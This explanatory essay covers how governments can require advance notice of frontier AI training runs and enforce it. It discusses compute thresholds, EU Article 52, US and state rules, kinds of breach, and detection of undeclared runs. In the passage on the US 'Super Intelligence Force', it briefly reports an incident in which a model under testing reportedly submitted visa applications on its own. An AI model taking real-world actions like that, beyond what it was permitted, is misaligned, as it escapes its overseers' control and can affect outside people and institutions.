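# Halting and punishing frontier AI training runs that start without required notice

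## What advance notice of a training run is, and where it is required

Advance notice of a training run, or prenotification, is a requirement that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tell a government about an unusually large training computation before it starts or passes a set size. The developer does not need permission. The European Union has such a requirement. The United States government announced one in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025.

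Any duty of this kind raises the question of what to do about a developer that trains without giving notice. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, answered in two sentences that the run "should be halted" and that the laboratory and data centre responsible may face sanctions that depend on their culpability. This leaves open who orders the halt, on what evidence and for how long, and how much culpability should change the penalty.

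### Training runs, compute and thresholds

A current AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Training sets the weights. Software feeds the model text, images or other data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is one such computation from beginning to end, and a frontier training run produces a model among the most capable of its time. Belfield uses a narrower definition, limited to models that are the largest yet and that may also pose significant risks to national security.

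Training happens on specialised chips in data centres. The developer, the company that designs and directs the run, may own the data centre or rent chips from a cloud company. The compute provider is whoever operates the chips. According to Belfield, training the most capable systems takes months and occupies a large fraction of a company's computing power.

Compute is the amount of processing that chips do, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the FLOP in a training run to the distance a car travels, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. The figure that appears most often in law is 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and a run gets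 40 per cent of that in practice, a run of this size would take about 7,900 years on one chip, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then multiply the result by six. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 10^26 FLOP. Being able to estimate compute in advance is much of its appeal to lawmakers. A regulator can also check compute after the run, and frontier amounts cost so much that a threshold (an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply) spares universities and small firms.

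Ideally, a law would base its duties on what a model can do. But as Belfield points out, developers and governments often learn of a capability only after training has finished, or even after release. By then, someone may have stolen the weights or the model may have done serious harm. Forecasts from smaller models are of limited help, because a model's prediction error falls quite smoothly with more compute, while its practical skills can improve suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and scores then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

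A compute threshold is therefore a proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate over time. Research cited in the same article estimates that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match the performance of today's 10^26 FLOP model with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models begin. That is a reason to lower the threshold over time, but Belfield expects it to rise so that it keeps covering only a handful of systems, and a single number cannot do both. A crude threshold is tolerable for a duty to file one notice, since a false alarm wastes little, but it is a much weaker basis for stopping a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

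### How notice differs from neighbouring duties

Prenotification is easy to confuse with four other duties that laws or proposals place on AI developers.

| Duty | What the developer must do | When | Must it wait for an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prenotification | Tell the regulator about a particular run | Before the run starts or crosses a threshold | No |
| Registration | Enter the company itself on an official list | Once, with updates | Depends on the law |
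| Incident reporting | Report a specific harm or dangerous event | After the event | No |
| Approval of a run | Obtain permission to train | Before the run starts | Yes |
| Approval of a release | Obtain permission to make the model available | After training, before release | Yes |

The last column matters most for enforcement. Where the law requires approval, a run without it is unlawful in itself, like building without a permit, and an order to stop enforces the rule. If the law requires only notice, the same run would have been lawful had the developer given notice, which takes an afternoon at most. An order to stop therefore needs a further justification. The obvious one is that notice is meant to let a regulator examine a run before there is a model to worry about, and when notice comes late, the model is already partly trained.

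Other duties do not replace advance notice. A regulator can learn from a register that a company trains large models, but not when the next run will start. Companies file incident reports only after something has gone wrong. Requiring approval before release protects the public from a product, but the approval comes too late if somebody steals the weights during training or if the developer uses the model internally for months before selling it.

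### Belfield's proposal, and what a notice could contain

Belfield describes notice as the first of several requirements that a government could introduce over years. Companies would begin by telling the government about planned frontier runs. As models grew more capable, the regulator would also require a risk assessment before each run, possibly as a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators of nuclear power plants prepare. Independent assessors could comment on the assessment, or auditors could carry it out themselves. Later still, companies might need the regulator's approval for each run, which it would give only if it was satisfied that the risks were low enough. Regulators already approve certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches in advance.

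Developers would also tell the government how they protect the training process and the weights, with requirements that tighten over time. Companies would report large data centres and large cloud jobs for foreign customers. Auditors of the biggest data centres could receive continuing, anonymised usage reports showing whether chips are busy but not what they are computing. Inspections might follow. The final measure is a "release gate", where regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a potentially high-risk model may go on the market, and could demand more tests, safeguards or further training if the results fall short. The scheme depends on controlling access to chips, so that a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them for a frontier run.

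The two sentences about halts and sanctions are in the part on usage reports and audits, not the part on notice. This makes sense because a government can only stop an undeclared run that it has found. The halt applies to runs that "fail to comply with set standards (such as prenotification)", so a developer that gave proper notice but broke a security rule could face one too. Under this wording, non-compliant runs *should* be halted, whereas those responsible *may* incur sanctions depending on culpability, so fault affects only the sanctions.

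Belfield argues that the burden would be light, since only five to ten companies matter, each attempts a frontier run once or twice a year, and they all do internal risk assessments anyway. This seems right for notice but is less convincing for approval, where the burden comes from waiting rather than paperwork. The whole scheme also depends on Belfield's openly stated assumption that frontier progress will keep requiring huge, visible concentrations of chips. If algorithms improved enough, or if developers learned to spread a run across many sites, the case for the scheme would be much weaker.

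How much a notice should contain depends on which of these steps it serves. The simplest notice contains only a name and a date. Belfield gives the example of national AI safety institutes telling each other that "Company X" intends to begin training on 1 September. A submission for risk assessment would also include evidence of the capabilities and risks the developer expects, details of information security, and plans for evaluating and testing the model.

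To be able to stop a run, the regulator would want to know the planned compute, the expected dates, the data centres and compute providers involved, and the name of someone who can shut the run down at any hour. It would also want to hear about changes, because a run can outgrow its plan. It could then compare declared runs with usage reports and investigate any computing use that those runs didn't explain. Without these details, it couldn't tell whether the run in a busy data centre had been declared.

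### The American duty of 2023 and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report "ongoing or planned" training of powerful models (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023, section 4.2). Because the duty covered planned training, it was a form of prenotification. Until the department set more detailed criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies also had to describe their security measures, state who held the weights, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for its legal authority.

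In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. Because runs take so much planning, companies would have had to report most of them before they began. Quarterly reporting is still poorly suited to stopping runs, since a company that decided on a run just after one filing and started it quickly could have been almost three months into training by the next.

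The bureau never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Belfield wrote in September 2024, when the order was still in force, and treated the American reporting duty as something to build on.

### The position in December 2026

In the EU, Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or when the provider learns that it will. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the revoked American order, so it covers considerably more models. Reaching it also triggers safety duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, says these duties apply to every company with a model of that size on the EU market unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

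California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, takes a different approach. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP, and sets stricter rules for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Starting a run can therefore bring a company under the law, but the duties that Kodama and Chen set out do not include telling the state that a run has begun. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess catastrophic risk and secure their weights. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send that office a summary, normally every quarter,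 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The state may well first learn of a model from that summary, when the developer is probably already using it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline for incident reports than the California law, 72 hours, and requires more detailed frameworks. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar, which suggests that New York doesn't require notice of training runs either, though they warn that their guide does not replace the statutes. Illinois has followed with SB 315. In *Trust but Verify*, written with a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) counts the New York and Illinois laws among the frameworks that California's SB 53 inspired.

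The reasoning behind these laws helps explain the omission. Legislators face what Ziosi calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench bad rules, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and public bodies check their claims. This approach does not strictly require the state to know about a run in advance. But notice would suit it well, because it is about the least burdensome evidence a government could ask for and would let officials start checking before the model is in use.

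Nothing has replaced the revoked duty at the federal level. The nearest thing is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", and can give it access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their ability in cyber operations. Coverage therefore depends on measured capability rather than the amount of compute, and the access period is set relative to release rather than the start of training. A model generally has to exist in some form before anyone can test it, so this procedure cannot serve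 as prenotification even when a developer cooperates fully. The part that would carry over to a notice regime is the set of conditions on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property that govern what the government receives, since a company's training schedule is a valuable secret.

Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading that section as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Those are all forms of approval, so the order does not expressly disclaim a duty to notify, but it does not create one either. Its opening criticism of "overly burdensome regulation" gives little reason to expect this administration to create one.

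On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes the AI company xAI) signed an accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

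Trump announced the new body that oversees this work, the "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, on 4 October. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). A day later, Trump had still not said what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It adopted a charter in mid-October, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). By then it had already taken its first "action". This was a response to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, as Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026).

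*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies agreed with the SI Force in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and none commits a company to tell the government before it starts a training run. A company that started a 10^27 FLOP run without notice would breach neither the June order nor the accord.

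### Halts and sanctions

A breach of a duty of notice calls for two separate decisions. The first is whether to order a halt, which is a compulsory stop to the run, either temporary or permanent. A halt is a protective measure that keeps a possibly dangerous model from being developed further while someone finds out what it is. The second decision is whether to sanction the people responsible, for example by fining them or cutting off their access to chips. A sanction is a response to what they did, so it must depend on how much they were to blame.

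A regulator can have grounds to halt a run without having grounds to punish anyone, and the reverse is also possible. If a developer honestly expects its run to stay under the threshold, then extends the training and crosses it without noticing, there may be nobody to punish. The regulator may still have good reason to pause the run until it has seen the risk assessment. If a developer hid a run that finished a year ago and the model turned out to be harmless, there is nothing left to halt, but the case for a penalty is strong.

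Whatever its purpose, a halt affects a developer much as a fine would, because tens of thousands of chips sit idle and a competitor gains weeks. That is a reason to tie the length of a halt to the question that justified it. Once the regulator has the information it needed and the risk is acceptable, the run should resume, even if the developer behaved badly. Extending the halt to teach the developer a lesson would punish it without first establishing fault.

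## What counts as a breach

Before a regulator can halt a run or fine anyone over a missing notice, it has to show that the developer owed one. This means establishing who had to notify, about which run, by what date, how accurate the notice had to be, and whether a later change required a new one. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act is a useful example because the duty is binding and a regulator can now enforce it.

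According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the relevant condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". In practice the condition is the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk". The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

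The article is short, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

### Who must notify, and about what

The provider must give notice. The provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. If company A pays company B to train a model and A then sells it, A is the provider, and neither B nor the data centre has to give notice. A company based outside the EU is also a provider if it sells its model in the EU.

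Tying the duty to the market causes some trouble because training comes months before any sale. The European Commission therefore expects notice from companies that are training, or planning to train, "with a view to placing the model on the market". It also counts internal use as placing on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. That still seems to leave out a developer that trains a very large model purely for its own research. Such a developer could exceed 10^25 FLOP many times over without breaching Article 52, even though a thief could steal the model's weights as easily as any others. The American order of 2023 avoided this gap by attaching the duty to training itself.

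The provider gives notice of a model, which the Commission defines broadly. A model begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and it includes everything the provider later does to it. A company therefore can't treat each stage of training as a new model and restart the count of training compute at zero.

### When a developer "knows"

Article 52 has two triggers for notice, and the earlier one matters more for stopping runs. A developer that knows its model will cross the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing, even if training has not begun. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate their total compute before they start the large run, and to notify it if the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, they should keep monitoring actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, and notify if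 either reaches the threshold.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, look more closely at when this knowledge arises. They divide development into six "knowledge points":

| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows | Problem with notice at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough model size, maximum available compute | Very uncertain |
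| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model design, amount of data, draft training plan | Compute still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Design tested on small models | Method may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved chips | Little time for the regulator |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First real usage figures | Late for prevention |
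| End of training | Usually 2–6 months later | Exact compute | Too late for prevention |

Erben and colleagues favour notice at resource commitment, when the company has high confidence in its estimate but has not yet used most of the compute. By then it can also supply the number and type of chips, their expected efficiency, and a minimum and maximum duration. The timings are rough. They put the final decision on compute three to four weeks before training, but acknowledge that companies disclose little about their planning.

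Sources differ on how sure a developer must be that its model will reach the threshold before it has to give notice. The European Commission says notice may be due once a provider "can reasonably foresee" that its model is "reasonably likely" to reach it. Erben and colleagues refer to "reasonable certainty", which requires more confidence. A company that put the chance at 60 per cent would probably have to notify under the Commission's test and might not under theirs. The Commission's test suits a duty that is so easy to meet, and it also prevents a company from avoiding the duty by declining to do the calculation. But the Act's phrase is "becomes known", and a court could take that to mean actual knowledge. A new statute could avoid the dispute by making the notice period run from an event with a clear date, such as the day the company approves the budget or reserves the chips.

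### How far a run can get in two weeks

The guidelines' formula for compute multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of that speed they achieve in practice). For the 100,000 chips of the earlier example, that gives

100,000 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

A training run on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days. Erben and colleagues note that an xAI cluster in Memphis reached that size in July 2024. They also note that each H100 has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format, and that training typically achieves 20 to 60 per cent of peak. Across that range, the run would take between two and six days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

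If the two weeks ran only from when the run crossed the threshold, notice would be due on day 17. By then the run would have used 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the threshold. Bigger clusters would exceed the threshold by even more. With a million such chips, the run would cross it in about seven hours and reach almost 50 times the threshold two weeks later.

Starting the clock when a company knows it will pass the threshold helps, but the deadline can still fall after training begins. If a company commits its chips two weeks before training, the deadline falls on the day training starts. If it commits them three days before, the deadline falls on day 11, when the run has already used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The requirement to notify "without delay" ought to prevent this, since a company with its estimate on file has no good reason to wait, but undue delay is harder to prove than a missed two-week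 deadline. A law meant to allow early intervention should require notice a fixed time before training starts and forbid the run from passing the threshold until the developer has filed.

### How accurate the notice must be

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a notice should include the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the method used to estimate it. Providers send the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform. The guidelines do not list the start date, the data centre or an emergency contact among these details, so a provider could comply in full without telling the Commission where the run is taking place or whom to contact in an emergency.

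The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 per cent. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may end up using 1.04 × 10^25, which is within that margin but above the notification threshold. The original estimate would not put the provider in breach, but failing to notify once monitoring showed that the run would exceed the threshold would.

Estimates made in good faith can also differ by more than 30 per cent if they use different methods. One method counts chip time, as above, and another works from the size of the model and its training data. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest requiring both estimates and combining them with a geometric mean (the square root of their product). They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.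 A gap that is larger than usual but below that threshold justifies little more than asking for the calculations.

A bigger source of disagreement is what to count. The Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and its recitals include synthetic data generation, the use of AI models to write training material. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count nearly all the compute they use on a project, because they could move compute into any exempt category. Erben and colleagues start from the narrower question of whether the computation directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Commission's rules fall between these two approaches.

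Here is how the three approaches would treat an invented project in which the developer does all the work itself:

| Activity | FLOP | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run and fine-tuning | 9 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Writing reusable, unpublished training text with another model | 1.5 × 10^24 | Counts | Excluded | Counts |
| Abandoned experiments that yielded only lessons | 3 × 10^24 | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
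| Training a larger "teacher" model for the final model to imitate | 4 × 10^24 | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Total | | 1.05 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.75 × 10^25 |

The same project can fall just under the threshold, just over it, or well over it, depending on how compute is counted. A regulator can therefore accuse a developer of undercounting only if the regulator published a counting standard first.

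Casper and colleagues make a reasonable case for counting teacher models. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the more powerful model from which V3 had learned. But a company may use one teacher for ten later models, and it is not obvious how much of the teacher to count towards each. A sensible compromise would be to keep the Commission's narrower count for deciding whether notice is due, but require developers to list what they left out. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that an auditor can check.

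They also want to exempt work done solely to reduce risks to society, so that nobody skips safety training to stay below a threshold. Erben and colleagues disagree because safety techniques often improve capabilities too, and the two are hard to separate. The Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming but counts all compute spent directly on updating weights, which would include safety training. Including it seems right for a duty that is so easy to meet.

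### Five kinds of breach

With these elements in place, it is possible to separate five breaches that people might otherwise lump together as "failure to notify".

| Breach | What the regulator must show | Position under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | The developer owed a notice and the deadline passed without one | A breach; the Commission may classify the model itself |
| Late notice | The notice arrived after the deadline | A breach, even if the contents are accurate |
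| Understated compute | The estimate was too low by more than the permitted margin | Leads to a breach if it hid a crossing; less clear if both figures exceed the threshold |
| False statement | A material fact in the notice was untrue when the developer gave it | The Commission may reverse an exemption that rested on it |
| Material departure | The notice was accurate, but the run later changed in a way that matters | No general duty to update |

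A notice sent only after the regulator has asked about the run should count as no notice. Otherwise, any developer could reduce its breach from no notice to late notice once it was caught. Understated compute and false statements should also be treated as separate breaches, because an estimate can be badly wrong even if the developer described its method and assumptions truthfully. A developer that reports 2 × 10^25 FLOP when it has already logged 4 × 10^25 has committed both. Its notice is defective even if it didn't know the figure was wrong, though knowledge affects the penalty.

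Article 52 is weak on material departures from a notice. A provider that notifies a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and then trains it to 2 × 10^26 owes no second notice under the article, because the model is already classified. The European Commission requires a new notice only if it has accepted a provider's argument that a model poses no systemic risk. The provider must then notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

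A regime that relies on notices to decide which runs to stop needs a wider duty to update. A change should count as material if it would have led the regulator to act differently. Moving the run to another data centre would qualify if the regulator needs to know where to send an order. Handing control of the weights to another company would also qualify, as would exceeding the notified compute by more than the permitted margin, but replacing a few hundred faulty chips would not. The developer should file the update before it makes the change. On the cluster of 100,000 chips, a run notified at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would reach that figure on day 15 and use up a 30 per cent margin on day 19, so the developer would have plenty of time to send a corrected figure.

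### Hard cases

*The run grows midway.* A developer with 20,000 of the same chips plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes 13 days and needs no notice. On day 10 the results look good, and managers extend the run to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It will now cross the threshold on day 15 and finish on day 22. The company has known this since day 10, so the outer deadline for filing is day 24, two days after training ends. If it files then, it can only have breached the requirement to file "without delay". This is another reason to require developers to file before a run crosses the threshold.

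After pre-training, a model may go through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Under the guidelines, this compute counts towards the same model's total, even if the training happens after release. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training therefore crosses the threshold once later stages add about 11 per cent. Later stages can add that much. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B used roughly 1 per cent of its pre-training compute, but that the later stages of DeepSeek's R1 used about 20 per cent of its total compute.

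When a model learns from its own attempts at a task, generating the attempts can take more compute than training on them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to train on it. An estimate that covered only the weight updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. If a company trains a model continuously, it may never make a final commitment of chips that could mark when it knew training would cross the threshold. In that case, Erben and colleagues suggest using the date when the company commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

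When one company builds on another's model, the European Commission normally treats the second company as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^25 FLOP. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the second company can't find out or estimate its compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the limit must submit its own notification.

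The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, so most companies that further train a powerful open model will not commit a breach. Yet modest further training can substantially change what a highly capable model can do, as Casper and colleagues point out. California's SB 1047, a bill that failed in 2024, addressed this with a separate threshold for further training of models it already covered. That approach is better for a notice duty because it measures the training added to an already powerful model, whereas the one-third rule becomes more lenient as the original model grows.

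*Affiliates divide the work.* If three subsidiaries each train the same weights for a month, their training counts toward one total. The guidelines support this by counting work done "on behalf of the provider", and they usually treat the coordinator of a consortium as the provider. Casper and colleagues similarly define a developer to include separate legal entities in formal partnership. Informal arrangements are harder to establish because there may be no contract. A statute could cover them by adding up all training on the same line of weights by companies under common control or acting together, however they describe their relationship. Renting chips from several cloud companies doesn't change the total, because all training of the model counts wherever it takes place.

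A developer whose capable model stays below the threshold has not breached the duty to notify. The European Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the Commission's *General FAQ* presents designation as the route for dangerous models that the threshold misses. The extra obligations then begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. If a provider should have notified and didn't, those obligations date back to when the model crossed the threshold, so the provider formally gains nothing by staying silent. To stop further training of a model below the threshold, the regulator needs a ground other than the missing notice.

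A developer must notify the Commission when its model exceeds the threshold, even if the model is weak. It can argue in the notice that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, using measured or forecast test results, but it carries the burden of proof and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards don't count as an argument. A developer that doesn't notify because it considers its model harmless is in breach, and rightly so, since the purpose of the notice is to let someone else check that judgement.

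### Is compute still the right trigger?

All of these definitions rely on training compute, which may be becoming a less reliable indicator of danger because of better algorithms and newer ways of improving models. Erben and colleagues describe how extra training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute raised a 1.3-billion-weight model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent. Models can also perform better by computing for longer when they answer a question, which adds nothing to the training total. A small model can learn from a large one at a fraction of the cost. Compute at best tracks capability, and the harm a capability can do also depends on how well society has prepared for it.

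The threshold is also too broad. Erben and colleagues expected that it might cover hundreds of models by 2026, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP. An internal Commission note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

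Erben and colleagues still defend using compute for the threshold, arguing that the alternatives are worse for this purpose. Outsiders can also check compute without seeing trade secrets, and techniques that need less compute still seem to build on a large pre-training run. The threshold doesn't need to catch everything, because designation can cover what it misses.

That defence is convincing for notice requirements, and it is stronger when defining a breach, because a company must be able to tell on the day it starts a run whether it is breaking the law. A published counting rule lets the company work that out to within a known margin. If the trigger were based on capability, the regulator would have to argue months later about what the company should have guessed. Capability tests are better suited to designating models after training has begun.

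Casper and colleagues would supplement the compute trigger with one based on development cost, so that a project that uses little compute but spends heavily on human-made data still comes to the regulator's attention. Accountants can audit spending, but a cost trigger would do little about a cheap model trained mostly on the outputs of another developer's expensive one.

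## How an undeclared run can be found and stopped

When a developer files no notice, the regulator has to learn of the run some other way. It needs to know where large numbers of AI chips are and what they are doing.

| Method | What a regulator learns | What it misses | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and ownership records | Who has enough chips for a large run | What the chips are doing; smuggled or resold chips | Yes, with gaps |
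| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Small or disguised sites | Yes, above about 10 megawatts |
| Cloud usage and billing records | Which customer used how many chips, for how long | Runs on a developer's own chips | Yes |
| Power measurement | Whether chips are training a model | Which model it is | Tested in simulation and on a single chip |
| Challenges to random chips | Whether a chip is as idle as its owner reports | What a busy chip is computing | Prototype only |
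| On-site inspection | Chip numbers, job records, staff accounts | Activity between visits, erased records | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Plans, purpose and intent | Projects whose staff stay silent | Yes |

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The group attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and the remainder to small and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites and had no legal power to demand answers.

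Satellite images can help find large sites by showing their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or water-cooled equipment that look out of place on a building as small as the one it occupies. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but none below.

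Whether that is good enough depends on the threshold. If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, as in the earlier examples, 3,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just over three months, in a building that satellites would probably miss. To reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time, a developer would need about 30,000 chips and 30 megawatts, which is much harder to hide, though Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But the companies most likely to train frontier models have well-known data centres, so an undeclared run is more likely to take place in a building the regulator already knows about.

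### Finding out what the chips are doing

Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of the information needed to find an undeclared run. Erben and colleagues point out that a customer's renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks is good evidence of a large training run. The records give only an upper limit on the run's size, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. A developer can also split a run between several cloud companies. If the developer owns the data centre, the records come from the suspect.

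*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses a stricter approach called compute accounting. The operator has to show that it used enough of its chip-hours for other work that the remainder could not have supported an undeclared run. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so its operator could rule out an undeclared run of that size by accounting for 68 per cent of them. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to account for 97 per cent. Ordinary record-keeping might achieve the lower figure, but the higher one leaves little room for breakdowns, idle time and small experiments.

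Power measurements could test whether the operator's account is true. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, usually about once a second, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Chips answering users' queries don't show this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole facility and developed a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the method detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

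They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the method. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale training, the irregular steps also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

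These results are promising, but all the data came from a model of a data centre. The basic model assumes the power swings reach the meter unchanged, but batteries that smooth the load to protect the grid would weaken them. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also set off the alarm. Most importantly for a notice regime, frontier developers train models lawfully all the time, so a meter can show that training is under way, but the regulator still has to check whether a notice covers it.

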